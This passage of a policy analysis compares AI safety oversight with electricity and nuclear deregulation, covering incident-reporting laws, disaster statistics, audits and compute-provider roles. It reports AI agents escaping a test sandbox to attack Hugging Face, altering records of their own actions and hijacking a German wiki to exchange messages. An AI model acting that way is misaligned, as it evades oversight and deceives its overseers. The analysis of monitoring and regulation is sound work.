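Lawmakers have started to create such a record. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law, SB 53, as a way to produce evidence for later policy while the risks are still uncertain. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws.

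| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; deaths or injuries from loss of control or from theft of a model; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents much like California's | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

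SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold." The threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as a second reason that the law excludes safety evaluations. The exclusion covers only deception of the developer in a test designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking. METR and Redwood found that agents had altered records of their own actions, so the deception clause arguably applied. But the clause also requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which leaves a lot to the judgement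 of the company deciding whether to report.

It is hard to tell what SB 53 has produced so far. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the state's first anonymised public summary is due by 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This duty is relevant because an internal model led the July attack, but the summaries assess risks rather than record incidents.

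The EU has received at least one report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case from the spring in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German website and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI kept the case quiet for weeks, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026). A European Commission spokesman confirmed the report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay." Still, the EU received an official report on the takeover of an unused website, while California did not require one on a break-in at a working company.

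The EU also has more power to follow up. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). To make reporting less risky for companies, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

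In November, California's government recommended expanding incident reporting. This followed dozens of recent escapes from test environments, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. If they pass, the number of official reports will probably jump, but that increase will not show that AI has become more dangerous.

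### How long a count would take

Suppose governments agreed on a definition of an AI disaster and learned about every one. They would still have very few cases to work with. If each developer has a yearly probability p of a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of seeing none in n years of operation is:

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians often reject a value of p, the yearly chance that a developer has a disaster, if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. If n firm-years pass without a disaster, the highest value not rejected is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Six developers operating for five years provide 30 firm-years. If none has a disaster, the upper limit is 3/30, or 10% a year for each developer. An exact calculation gives 9.5%.

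A 10% annual risk of disaster per developer would be terrible, because six developers would have a 47% chance of at least one disaster every year. But five years without a disaster would barely rule out a risk that high, and would be compatible with a 5% risk, at which six developers would have about a one in five chance of getting through five years without a disaster.

The limit is even weaker if the developers' risks are linked, for example because their models share a flawed component. If all six fail together or not at all, five years provide only five observations, and a clean record excludes only risks above about 45%. The calculation also assumes the risk stays the same from year to year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a record from five years ago mostly concerns systems that nobody uses any more.

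To judge a policy, a government would need to detect a change in the risk, which takes much longer. Suppose a safe industry has a 0.5% risk of disaster per developer per year and a dangerous one has a 1% risk. Over 1,800 developer-years, the safe industry would have nine disasters on average and the dangerous one 18. An analyst who called an industry dangerous if it had at least 15 disasters would mislabel the safe one about 4% of the time and miss the dangerous one about 21% of the time. Those error rates are ordinary for a scientific study, but six developers would need 300 years to provide the data.

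Even that assumes the analyst already knows that 0.5% is the right benchmark. To compare disasters before and after splitting compute from models, a government would need around 3,700 firm-years of data from each period, which means each period would have to last more than 600 years. Outage statistics avoid this problem because interruptions are common. A utility with a million customers and the average American interruption rate records 1.5 million customer interruptions a year. Many of these come from the same faults, so they are not all independent evidence, but there are enough to show a change within a few years.

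### Paying for fewer failures

Regulators can also tie electricity companies' revenue to their outages. Ofgem, the energy regulator in Great Britain, raises or lowers what local network companies may earn depending on how many customers lose power and for how long. The AI equivalent might be a bonus for developers with good safety test results, or a fine for each reported incident.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why such payments can backfire. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If putting more effort into one task makes the others harder to work on, a reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out.

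In a simple version for AI, a developer puts effort x into passing safety tests and effort y into preventing dangers that no test covers. The regulator pays a reward w for each unit of x. The developer gets a benefit m from each unit of y, perhaps because its staff care about the public. Let the cost of the effort be x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy, where k, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks compete for the same people and computers. When the developer does some of both, its best choice of y is:

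y = (m − kw) / (1 − k²)

A higher w therefore means a lower y. If m is 1 and k is 0.5, a reward of 1 leads the developer to put equal effort, about 0.67, into both tasks. A reward of 2 raises x to 2 and cuts y to zero, so the developer's test results triple and it stops working on everything else. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an important task can't be measured, an employer may do better with a fixed salary than with a bonus.

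Electricity has a mild form of the problem. A payment that leaves out major storms encourages a company to fix everyday faults before it protects a substation from floods. But customers care about everyday outages too, and some work, such as cutting back trees, reduces both everyday and storm outages. In the formula, k would then be negative, and rewarding one task would help the other. Some AI safety work may have the same effect, since better monitoring can catch both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Training a model to do well on a particular test is much less likely to help with anything else.

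A fine for each reported incident would also discourage AI developers from looking for incidents, many of which they find themselves. A power outage, by contrast, is obvious even if the company doesn't look for it. If OpenAI had owed a fine for each of its dozens of cases, it would have had a reason to end its review in July.

Holmström and Milgrom also applied their theory to ownership. A company can pay its employees a salary that does not depend on this month's output, but an outside contractor's income usually depends on what it sells. By the same logic, a developer that has lost the support of a cloud business might concentrate on what customers will pay for and put less effort into safety that they can't see. This is only a possibility, though, and an integrated company that promotes managers for launching products on time gives them much the same incentive.

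### Near misses and audits

Nuclear regulators study minor faults at reactors as signs of accident risk, and an AI regulator could do something similar. If near misses happened 100 times as often as disasters, and in a fixed proportion to them, the 1,800 firm-years in the earlier calculation would fall to 18, which six developers could provide in three years.

To start counting AI safety failures, METR has proposed that AI companies log cases in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users, and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of such cases across all the major AI companies.

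Near misses reliably indicate the risk of disaster only if the two occur in a fixed proportion. Nobody knows how many escapes from a test environment correspond to one disaster, and the number probably changes as models become more capable. The share of near misses that gets reported also changes. If developers notice 20% of them one year and 60% the next, reports will triple even if the models behave as before. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment, which did not mean that other companies had no escapes. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. Ranking companies by number of reports would have made the most open ones look the least safe.

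A regulator could therefore give more weight to how a developer found each incident than to how many it reported. It could record how long the developer took to notice and whether an outsider noticed first. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week to notice, and the victim noticed first. A developer can improve on these measures by monitoring its models better, but the quickest way to reduce its incident count is to stop looking for incidents. Developers could still hide the incidents they missed, so the regulator would also need reports from victims, cloud companies and employees.

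Audits can be done before anything goes wrong. An auditor can check whether alerts reach the people who can stop a test, which would have been useful at OpenAI in June. California has passed two laws to develop AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations, which a California State Assembly analysis calls "super-auditors" because they can judge whether a model goes beyond the minimum legal requirements. The state's November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory throughout a model's training and use.

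But an audit measures only what the auditor examines, so Holmström and Milgrom's problem returns if developers know the checklist in advance. It would help if auditors could choose their own questions, arrive without notice and publish their findings without the developer's approval. METR and Redwood had unusually detailed records but agreed not to investigate important questions.

Near-miss reports and audits are probably good enough to find specific dangers and to show whether a company responds to them. They are less suited to measuring whether a structural reform has made the industry safer, unless the same reporting rules apply for several years before the reform and continue after it. A government considering a split between compute and models would have to start collecting those reports well before any change in ownership.

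## Nuclear plant safety after utilities sold their reactors

American reactor owners had long reported malfunctions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which had to keep reporting. Economists therefore had consistent safety records from before and after the sales, and could compare the reactors that changed hands with those that did not.

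Nuclear safety is the part of electricity's record that most resembles AI. The worst failure at a reactor is a meltdown, which is rare and severe and can harm people who never bought the plant's power. Outage statistics such as SAIDI don't measure how close a plant has come to one. The reactor sales also raised the question of whether a company under competitive pressure will save money on precautions its customers can't see, which people now ask about AI developers. A study of deregulated airlines, railways and British nuclear plants had given some reason for optimism by finding no widespread safety lapses, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*.

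### More electricity from the same reactors

When a regulated utility's reactor broke down, the utility ran more expensive plants and usually recovered the extra cost from its customers. State commissions could refuse to allow this but rarely did, because bad management was hard to tell from bad luck and no commission wanted to seem to be hurrying a reactor back into service. An independent producer sells at market prices, so its reactor earns nothing while shut.

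Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that reactors performed about 10% better after these changes, mainly because their outages got shorter. They valued the extra electricity at $2.5 billion a year. In a preliminary draft of the study, Davis and Wolfram (2011) describe a monthly record of every reactor's output from 1970 to 2009, with more than 36,000 observations. Their main equation is, in simplified form:

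Y = b × D + A + R + M + e

Selling a reactor raised its monthly output by about 10 percentage points, measured as a percentage of what its designers intended. This estimate adjusts for the reactor's age, its permanent features, such as its design, and anything that affected all reactors that month. Unsold reactors were producing 87% of their design output in 2000, so there was little room for a bigger gain.

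Utilities did not choose which reactors to sell at random. Most of the sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest, and they had been performing worse than the others. From 1996 to 1998, ten reactors had outages of a year or more, after NRC inspectors found dozens of problems at several plants. Utilities later sold seven of those ten, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of new ownership. But Davis and Wolfram still estimated a large gain when they left out the long outages. In every state but Michigan, either all the reactors changed hands or none did, which gave buyers little chance to pick the ones most likely to improve. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicates the rise in output.

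Higher output could be a good or a bad sign for safety. Owners do much of their maintenance while a reactor is shut for refuelling, so a shorter outage could mean they organised the work better or skipped some of it. The draft also reports that average employment fell by 18% at six sold plants and by 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few to prove much, but people had worried about fewer workers and shorter outages.

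### Whether the reactors became safer

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities sold their reactors. In a later article, Hausman describes four measures of safety: initiating events (unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction), the number of fires, the number of escalated enforcement actions by the NRC, and the radiation that employees receive.

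Hausman compared the change at sold reactors with the change at unsold ones over the same period. This helps separate the effect of a sale from the industry-wide decline in emergency shutdowns. For example, if initiating events fell from 1.2 to 0.6 a year at sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at unsold ones, only 0.3 of the 0.6 drop at sold reactors would count as an effect of the sale. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' technology and size.

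All four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors were running more of the time. Hausman calls the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are infrequent, but the results held up in several versions of the analysis. For example, reactors averaged 0.73 emergency shutdowns a year between 1999 and 2009, according to Davis and Wolfram's draft. At that rate, 48 reactors would have about 35 a year, and chance alone would commonly move the total by about six in either direction.

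Davis and Wolfram had themselves estimated that emergency shutdowns fell 30% after a sale. If the sales had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only suggestive evidence that safety improved. It is better evidence against a decline in safety, because the results in their draft rule out an increase in shutdowns of more than about 5%.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the research on initiating events, which they define more narrowly as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with the methods and data, they found that the effect of a sale was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was not significant when they used only pre-2008 data, or when they dropped only 2008 and 2009. Stopping before 2008 discards much of the experience under new owners,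 so a weaker result is unsurprising. The second test casts more doubt on the effect, because a lasting improvement in management should not depend on two particular years.

Hausman (2019) responded to Lei and Tsai's criticism in *Comment*, a two-page reply in the same volume of the journal. They disagree about how much the sales improved safety and how certain anyone can be about it. Lei and Tsai do not report that safety got worse, and their criticism concerns initiating events, not fires, enforcement actions or radiation.

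It is well established that output rose after the sales, but doubtful that safety improved. The sales probably did not make everyday safety much worse, which is still important because many people expected new owners to cut corners.

Hausman's study provides much less evidence about meltdowns. Hausman acknowledges that catastrophe is the most important risk and that nobody can measure it directly, and therefore has to assume that it rises and falls with the measured events. That assumption is weak for emergency shutdowns. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* has excluded uncomplicated shutdowns from its list of warning signs since 1988, because most of them pose little risk. Sold reactors could have had fewer of these shutdowns without becoming any less likely to melt down.

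### How lost sales could pay for safety

Hausman argues that safety improved because unsafe events close plants, and closures are expensive for an owner who sells at market prices. Nuclear fuel is cheap and most other costs continue whether or not the reactor runs, so nearly all the lost revenue is lost profit. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the loss at about $120,000 an hour for a typical plant. At that rate, a 30-day closure would cost about $86 million.

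Suppose a $500,000 repair would reduce the chance of such a closure by one percentage point. That reduction is worth about $860,000 to an independent owner, so the owner should make the repair. A utility that can pass on the costs of both the repair and a closure has little financial reason to make the repair or to skip it.

But the same incentive discourages an owner from stopping the plant to check for danger. If engineers suspect a crack and need three days to look for it, the inspection costs about $8.6 million in lost sales. Financially, the inspection is worthwhile only if the crack has more than a 10% chance of causing the 30-day closure. If the crack could lead to a meltdown, the public would want the owner to stop at a much lower chance than that. The owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited, so the owner's own losses do not fully reflect the danger.

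The regulator therefore has to be able to order a reactor to shut down. Hausman says the mechanism relies heavily on this power and that the result might disappear if safety rules became less strict. The mechanism also depends on the plant having a profitable future, because an owner who expects to close a reactor soon has less to lose from a breakdown and may put off repairs.

### Inspectors who can stop a plant

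The NRC looks for problems at reactors itself instead of waiting for owners to report them. It says it keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant, and an NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." The NRC also grades every reactor each year. For 2025, it put 90 of 95 reactors in the highest of five categories, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

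Some statistical evidence also suggests that scrutiny helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many adjustments for other differences between reactors. The reviews may have caught defects, but these reactors could also have differed in ways the data do not show.

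In 2026 the NRC announced revisions to this oversight that it expects to reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, while keeping the resident inspectors. In a paper, NRC staff call the revisions the most substantial change since the current inspection process began more than 25 years ago. The agency argues that plants have performed well and that some inspections take a lot of staff time but find very little. Hausman's warning applies here, since the favourable evidence comes from a period with more inspection.

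AI developers have no resident inspectors. California's new auditing laws and the European Commission's power to demand documents are steps towards outside scrutiny. Representative Jayapal's framework would go further, with federal inspectors who could order an emergency shutdown. Such an inspector at OpenAI might have asked in late May why agents in a test were reaching the internet.

But a nuclear inspector also has detailed rules to enforce. A reactor's licence specifies which safety equipment must work and how long it can be out of service. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, the limit for one emergency cooling system is 14 days. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to stop testing a model's hacking ability whenever monitoring of the model's network connections fails. Regulators could write rules like that now for known dangers, but a complete set would be much harder to write,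 because developers replace their models every few months, whereas engineers have studied the same reactors for decades.

### Minor events that point to a meltdown

The NRC's precursor programme estimates the meltdown risk from minor events. When something goes wrong, analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already failed. If safety equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

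Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two backup generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start. If neither starts, the staff have a 5% chance of not restoring power in time. The chance of core damage is:

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002

That is one in 50,000, which makes the event a precursor. If one generator had already broken down, the chance would be 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000, and the same loss of power would be a significant precursor. The method accounts for both what went wrong and how many defences were left. This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently, which they may not do if a flood reaches both.

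*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) states that owners filed 165 event reports in 2024 and that the NRC identified ten precursors, one of them from an inspection rather than an owner's report. The total for the previous ten years was 74, the lowest for any decade since the programme began. But two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a simple count would have been misleading. The total also doesn't show that failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record.

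It is less certain that fewer minor events mean fewer disasters. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but the distribution of losses among the most severe incidents did not change significantly. Each incident was apparently as likely as before to become very costly. If so, severe accidents should have become rarer along with minor ones, and counting incidents is useful. The data on severe losses are sparse, though, so the proportion of incidents that became very costly may have changed undetected.

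Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how likely a minor AI incident was to become a disaster. In the Hugging Face incident, the barriers around OpenAI's test failed and OpenAI's staff did not act on early warnings, but the victim's monitoring worked. An analyst could list those defences as they would a reactor's. But calculating how close the incident came to a disaster would also require knowing how often potential victims have good monitoring and what the agents would have done with more time.

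An AI company's defences would be even less independent than a reactor's, because an AI agent that gets past one barrier can study the next for weaknesses. Multiplying each barrier's chance of failure could therefore greatly understate the chance that they all fail. So AI companies cannot yet use near misses, as the NRC does, to compare a faulty safeguard with other faults by how much each adds to the risk of disaster.

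### Review by competitors

Reactor owners also inspect each other. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit that monitors plants closely and puts pressure on poorly run ones. An accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so every owner has a reason to care how its competitors operate.

Nuclear operators can cooperate on safety with relatively little commercial risk, because a plant can normally sell all its power at the market price and does not lose customers if a competitor's reactor becomes safer. AI developers that cooperated in the same way would show their rivals how they train, test and monitor models, which could help those rivals build a better product. Antitrust law would also make it risky for reviewers from competing companies to agree that one of those companies should delay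 a release.

Independent researchers could do some of this work without those conflicts. METR and Redwood Research did so after the Hugging Face attack, but only at OpenAI's invitation and within agreed limits. A permanent body that every large developer had to let in would have more authority.

### Whether a safety failure stops an AI developer's revenue

Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $19 billion by March 2026, or about $52 million a day. If a serious safety failure shut down all of its services for a week, it would lose around $365 million in revenue. Anthropic would therefore have at least as strong a financial reason to prevent such a failure as the owner of a nuclear plant.

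But most AI safety failures do not automatically shut anything down. A reactor has systems that stop it when they detect certain faults, while a model that helps a criminal can keep earning its developer money from millions of other customers. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so it did not need to interrupt any product.

Customers could impose the loss by leaving. That could hurt a developer more than a temporary closure hurts a reactor's owner, because a reactor can sell its full output again as soon as it restarts. But customers have little reason to leave over harm to strangers. A government could impose the loss more reliably by ordering the developer to withdraw the model. Even then, some customers would switch to an older model from the same company, so the developer would lose only part of its revenue. A government could also fine the developer. The EU's maximum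 fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue.

These penalties would work only if someone found out about the failure. A grid operator notices within seconds when a large reactor stops, and owners report each reactor's status to the NRC every day. An AI developer may be the only party able to detect a failure, and the threat of a withdrawal order gives it a reason not to look. The nuclear mechanism therefore needs both a regulator that can stop sales and a source of information that the company does not control.

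Hausman's point about plants near closure also applies to AI developers that are running out of money. A developer that needs a successful release to survive the next few months has little reason to worry about revenue it might lose in three years. If a split from cloud companies left some developers in that position, future profits would do little to motivate them to be careful.

### What the reactor sales separated

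Selling the reactors separated them from the utilities that owned the wires and served customers, exposed them to market prices, and put many of them under companies that already ran several others. The three largest owners eventually controlled a third of US nuclear capacity. A company with several reactors can move experienced staff between plants and spread good practices. Davis and Wolfram attribute only a small part of the increase in output to this consolidation in their draft, but it may have affected safety too. Splitting AI developers from compute providers would not put more developers under experienced management.

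Each sale also transferred the whole plant, including the reactor, control room and backup generators, so the people responsible for preventing an accident still controlled the equipment they needed. Splitting AI compute from AI models would put the developer in one company and the machines that run its models in another. If the developer's safeguards depend on those machines, the split would put equipment needed for safety under another company's control, which separating power plants from retailers did not do.

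Reactors do depend on an outside supplier for one important part of their safety, the grid power that normally runs their cooling systems. Their fuel keeps producing heat after they shut down, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid supply, a tsunami then destroyed the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. Both of the "important" precursors in the United States between 2015 and 2024 were losses of outside power.

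Tsai, who also co-wrote the reanalysis of Hausman's work, studied grid problems that shut down American reactors or cut off their outside power between 1990 and 2011 in *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. These problems became significantly more likely once a region had set up an organised wholesale market and handed its grid to an independent operator. The study compares regions with and without such a market, regardless of who owned the reactors, so it does not measure the effect of selling a plant.

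Tsai attributes the increase to changes in how operators ran the grid. Markets sent more power over longer distances, which created conditions that the plants' designers had not analysed. A change on the grid side of the split therefore affected safety at the plants. Tsai did not find that the increase came from equipment failures or human error, which are the causes one would expect if the owners of the wires had cut maintenance spending.

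A compute provider could create a similar problem for an AI developer by moving the developer's work to different machines, or by changing how it records activity, without knowing that the developer's monitoring relied on the old arrangement. This could happen even if both companies spent as much on safety as before. Tsai recommended that all reactor owners recalculate their risk of core damage to account for the less predictable grid. After a split, AI developers would likewise need to reassess their safeguards, and their contracts would have to require compute providers to warn them of such changes in advance.

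## Who produces AI safety, and how separation would change spending on it

Power plants, networks and the system operator together keep the electricity supply reliable, and customers can lose power if any one of them does its part badly. Unbundling divided that work, and regulators had to restore coordination through contracts, standards and independent operators.

Most of the work that makes an AI model safe happens inside one company, the developer, and splitting compute from models would not break up that company. But a split could change what the developer pays for compute, who funds the developer and how many rivals it has, and each of these could change how much it spends on safety.

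### What the developer controls

If a model might help a criminal break into computer systems, its developer can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, and its testers then try to get around the refusals. If they succeed, the developer can train the model further, add a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, or sell the model only to customers it has checked. The developer decides whether the result is good enough to release. After the release, it watches for misuse and can withdraw the model.

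Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the risks in much the same way. He writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, and that loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. Amodei runs a developer, which might lead him to see developers as central, but the Hugging Face incident supports his view because OpenAI ran that test and decided which safeguards to turn off.

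A compute provider supplies the machines for all these steps but usually makes none of the decisions. The division is less clear when a cloud company offers a developer's model to its own customers, because the cloud company then handles some of the model's use and may do part of the monitoring.

### What a compute provider can do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how compute providers could contribute to AI safety, and proposed four roles for them. It compared providers to banks, which must check customers' identities and help stop illegal payments, and to airlines, which check passengers and refuse to board some of them.

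| Role | What the provider would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Guard buildings and networks, and help protect models from theft | The developer's own staff and systems can still let a thief in |
| Record-keeping | Record who used how much computing, and when | The records cover only that provider's machines |
| Verification | Check who the customer is and what kind of job is running | The provider cannot see training data or safety tests without access to the customer's data and code |
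| Enforcement | Refuse or cut off computing for customers who break the rules | The customer may have machines elsewhere |

Security is the largest contribution providers already make. A thief would want to copy a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. A provider can keep intruders out of the building, stop one customer from reaching another's files, and spread the cost of good security over many customers. But if a thief steals the password of an engineer who is allowed to copy the weights, the provider's systems may treat the thief as a legitimate user. Heim and colleagues therefore describe security as a shared responsibility, and warn that the provider's protection could be ineffective if the developer neglects its own.

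Record-keeping takes little extra work, because providers already measure use in order to send bills. They can estimate the size of a training run without looking at the model:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed used × time

Suppose a customer runs 40,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the job uses 40% of that speed. The total is about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26, so this run would have exceeded it. The order also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but researchers have continued to develop the idea of reporting by cloud companies.

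Some later proposals would give providers more to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring cloud companies to link all use to verified identities, report suspicious activity, and deny large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified. Regulators would inspect their records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the duties governments might impose into four kinds. Three fall mainly on developers, which would notify the government before a large training run, describe their security, and share safety test results. The other, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, falls mainly on whoever runs the compute.

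More recent work examines more closely what providers would miss. If the customer in the example ran half of its job at each of two providers, each provider would see about 6 × 10^25 operations, and neither would have anything to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of provider records, which do not add up use across companies or cover machines that a developer owns. Software that tries to recognise training runs also becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work around. However, a large training run works best in one place, so splitting it has a drawback.

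A provider can monitor a large training run much more easily than the use of a finished model. The training run has one identifiable customer and lasts for weeks, while a popular model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other software. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), customer checks are better suited to training runs, and monitoring individual requests intrudes more on privacy. Open-weight models make monitoring harder still, because people can run them outside the large clouds.

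A provider could look for unusual patterns of computing without reading the requests. For example, a customer using AI to search a great deal of software for security flaws might need an exceptional amount of computing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers such monitoring possible in principle, but doubts that dangerous use would reliably stand out from ordinary heavy use, and questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially realistic.

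With these limits, a provider can help with security and report what it observes, but it is a poor substitute for the developer. It can report that someone trained a very large model, but usually not whether the model is dangerous.

### Whether a neutral provider would report more

If Alphabet sold Google Cloud, the people who train and test Gemini and decide when to release it could all stay together. Such a split therefore threatens safety less directly than splitting an electricity company threatens reliability. Security is the main exception, because guards, network engineers and some monitoring tools might go with the cloud company while the model's weights stayed on that company's machines. Anthropic already tries to secure its models under such an arrangement, since it rents much of its compute.

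A separate provider might also report on a developer more reliably. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and a report to the government would reduce the developer's value by 5%. The cloud company would lose $2.5 billion on its shares by making the report. A provider with no shares would not have that reason to keep quiet. A provider that sells its own models can have the opposite bias. SpaceX rents a data centre to Anthropic and competes with it, so a report that delayed Claude could help SpaceX sell Grok.

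Separation would remove both of those conflicts, but compute owners would still earn rent from the AI companies they might need to report. Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 is $15 billion a year, and few compute owners would be eager to report a customer that pays that much. A legal duty to report would do more than a ban on owning shares. Banks also earn money from the customers they have to report, and they file reports because the law requires it.

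A government could impose that duty on integrated companies too. Heim and colleagues include companies that supply their own compute, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. Without a split, however, Google would be reporting on itself. An outside provider would hold a second set of records, which a regulator could compare with the developer's account. This may be the best safety argument for separation, although independent inspectors with access to Google's data centres could provide much the same check.

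The outside provider might know less about what it was seeing. Engineers who work alongside a model team know what a normal job looks like and can ask what a strange one is for. In the Hugging Face case, a compute provider might have noticed unusual traffic leaving its network. But to understand the problem, it would have had to know that the agents were supposed to be offline. OpenAI's own staff knew that and still missed the significance of the warnings.

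A neutral provider might also care less about safety. A cloud company that owns part of a developer loses money if a scandal ruins the developer, while a neutral provider may be able to rent the machines to someone else. This matters less for theft, because a provider known for letting customers' secrets be stolen would soon lose business. It matters more for misuse by a developer's users, because the public would be unlikely to blame the provider.

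### More rivals

The indirect effects of a split could be larger than these. One would come from new developers entering, if neutral providers made it easier for them to start. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how the number of competitors affects safety.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

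Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. The cost is that its AI becomes more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

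s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. The risk rises to 33% with three teams, 50% with four and 67% with six. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being careless.

This supports the fear that a split would add developers, but the result depends on what the teams know. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, more teams can make the race safer. For μ = 5 and e = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case gives a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five.

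If every team knows the others' capabilities, more teams again mean more danger. When competition is fierce, this is also more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks. A cloud company that serves several developers can learn something about their progress from how they use its machines, so regulators have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to stop it from passing that information on.

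The percentages are illustrations and don't estimate the real risk. The model has one winner, one disaster and no regulator, and in it precautions only slow a team down. Still, its central assumption has support inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement about competitive pressure, reports 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies.

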